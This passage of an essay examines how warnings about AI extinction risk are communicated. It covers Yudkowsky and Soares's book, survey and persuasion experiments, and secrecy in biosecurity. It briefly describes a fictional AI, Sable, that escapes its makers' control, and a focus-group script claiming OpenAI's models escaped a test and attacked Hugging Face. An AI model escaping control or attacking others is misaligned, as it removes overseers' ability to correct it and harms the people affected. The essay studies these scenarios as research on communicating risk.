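*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* needs much less technical detail. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that companies grow AI systems through training rather than designing them piece by piece, so nobody can choose exactly what goals a system ends up with. They argue that a superintelligence with almost any goal would have uses for the world's matter and energy that left no room for people. Readers don't have to know how companies will build a superintelligence, only that they will use something like present methods.

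The book compares this with playing chess against a far stronger opponent, where you can be confident that you will lose even if you can't predict a single move. If that is right, a warning about the outcome can be more reliable than any particular scenario, because many different paths lead to the same outcome. That would also be a good reason to leave the mechanism out of the warning.

Yudkowsky and Soares still included a story about an AI called Sable that escapes its makers' control. Sable has a better long-term memory than earlier models and does much of its thinking in something other than English, so the story is about as specific on these points as *AI 2027*. They present the story as only one of many ways things could go. Evidently they thought readers would want at least one concrete example.

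*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* goes further than *AI 2027* on the risk of speeding up AI. It calls for an international ban on building superintelligence and argues that publishing research on more efficient and powerful AI techniques should be illegal. In 2018, MIRI had asked only its own staff to withhold such work.

The book became a bestseller, and its admirers included former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry. In March 2026 Soares gave a 13-minute talk about it at Harvard, followed by a longer conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin and audience questions. Kestin asked whether language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing and may understand human values better. Answering this properly requires discussing how the systems work.

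Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after. They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly bad if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people they could match, the average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. It depended a good deal on how much people already knew:

| Previous familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
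|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate questions like the one about language models. If so, an argument from principle may work well on newcomers while experts want the mechanism. But only two of the ten experts changed their answers. The audience had chosen to attend, the survey had no control group, and people who have just heard a speaker may feel some pressure to agree, even when they answer anonymously.

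### What the experiments varied

Other researchers have compared messages on larger groups. Georgiadis, in *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*, showed people news articles or videos. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, a study for an Oxford master's degree, Johanna randomly assigned people to a fearful, hopeful or mixed article, or to a control group. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, each person read one short argument.

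In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked people to pick the most and least compelling of four messages. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments to test whether warnings about extinction make people care less about problems AI already causes.

| Study | Sample | What varied | Main result |
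|---|---|---|---|
| Georgiadis | 500 Americans and Dutch | The article or video | The average estimate of AI causing extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3% |
| Johanna | 1,200 Americans | Emotional tone | 9% rated the risk extremely high after the fearful article, against 2% in the control group |
| AI Impacts | About 500 Americans in the main poll | The argument | The average estimate of extinction or severe disempowerment rose by 1.3 points |
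| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 Americans | Theme and persuasive tactic | Messages about jobs did best and messages about existential risk did worst |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Over 10,000 people in the US and UK | The kind of risk described | Concern about present harms stayed high |

None of these experiments tested the same warning with and without technical detail. They show that messages can change people's answers, at least briefly, but not whether describing the AI's design would make a warning more convincing.

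Even the changes they found need careful interpretation. Georgiadis had no control group. AI Impacts included a control, an argument that AI might contribute a lot to making music, which people rated the third most compelling of the eleven. It was also among the three that did least to raise estimates of the danger, but the real arguments as a group were not clearly better at raising them. In an earlier round with 40 people, where each argument came with counterarguments, 21 lowered their estimates and only seven raised them. In the main poll, an argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. One reader offered the plausible explanation that it told people experts put the chance of extinction at perhaps 5%, well below the 24% that participants gave on average before reading anything.

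Trippenbach and colleagues think both 2025 warnings face psychological obstacles. People avoid reminders of death, which is a problem for a book with "Everyone Dies" in its title. People also underestimate exponential growth, so the rapid progress in *AI 2027* feels unrealistic. But the study measured which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a politician. Someone could believe a warning about extinction and still be more willing to sign a petition about jobs.

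A real event may be more persuasive than any description. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups in which people rated a script as they heard it. In July the script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of how OpenAI's models had escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face. Engagious found a sizable effect, but it published no scores or sample sizes and had also changed other parts of the script.

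The Hugging Face account described concretely what the AI did and hardly needed to explain how it worked. Engagious also found that people supported six specific policies, such as a way to switch AI off in a crisis, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. That supports the view that a public campaign can leave out the mechanism. But concrete stories can backfire. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes software that helps people write a story about living with the results of a policy, on subjects other than AI risk. A specific detail helped them imagine the consequences but also gave them something to reject.

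Technical readers may need more detail. In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns showed introductory readings on AI safety to 28 machine learning researchers, who preferred the more technical and less philosophical ones. This is the closest anyone has come to testing the effect of technical detail, but the preferred readings were also aimed at machine learning researchers and often written by them, so the familiar style might explain the preference. Longer conversations can also work. Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the risks, and *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* reports that 51% said five or six months later that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs.

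Unfortunately, the people who most want the technical details are also the ones best able to use them.

### What secrecy has cost in biosecurity

People who try to prevent catastrophic pandemics have long kept their threat models private, because a detailed description of a dangerous pathogen could help someone make it. One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, drawing on the experience of several colleagues, wrote that newcomers to their part of the field therefore could not learn the reasoning behind its priorities. They deferred to a few senior people, above all the staff of Open Philanthropy, who were too busy to explain it to everyone individually. Many newcomers thought about only a handful of approved projects. One researcher was tired of people asking whether they were going to work on protective equipment or ultraviolet light, as if those were the only options.

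Protective equipment shows why outsiders need some of the hidden reasoning. Buying high-quality powered respirators for 80 million people, 1% of the world's population, would cost about $40 billion at $500 each. They last around five years, so maintaining the stockpile would cost about $8 billion a year before storage. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the likelihood of a pandemic that would defeat ordinary masks, and advocates can't make that case fully without discussing what such a pathogen might be like. Donors also can't easily compare the danger with that from AI. A professor sympathetic to the field said they could not understand how its members expected to solve a problem without being able to discuss the nature of it.

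The silence had other reasons besides dangerous information. A grantmaker who replied to the contributor admitted that explaining decisions takes time and that openness can upset donors or cause bad publicity, but thought these obstacles were easier to remove.

The contributor contrasted all this with the thriving public discussion of AI alignment. *AI 2027* lays out its threat model and Byrnes has published his, so outsiders can see that they disagree about whether language models lead to superintelligence, and can ask which view the evidence supports. If both had stated only the conclusion that AI might kill everyone, a funder would have had no way to choose between research on language models and research on brain-like reward functions.

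A partial solution is to publish the facts that a decision depends on and leave out the design. Someone deciding about respirators would need to know how a pathogen spreads, how deadly it is and how long the danger lasts, but not its name or genetic sequence. For AI, an official might need to know how much computing power a dangerous system requires and how much warning there will be. Byrnes's guess that one consumer graphics card could be enough for training would be very important to that official, and it doesn't reveal how the cortex learns. But the guess is only as reliable as the argument for it, and if that argument depends on a secret algorithm, officials have to take the researcher's word for it, much as newcomers to biosecurity do.
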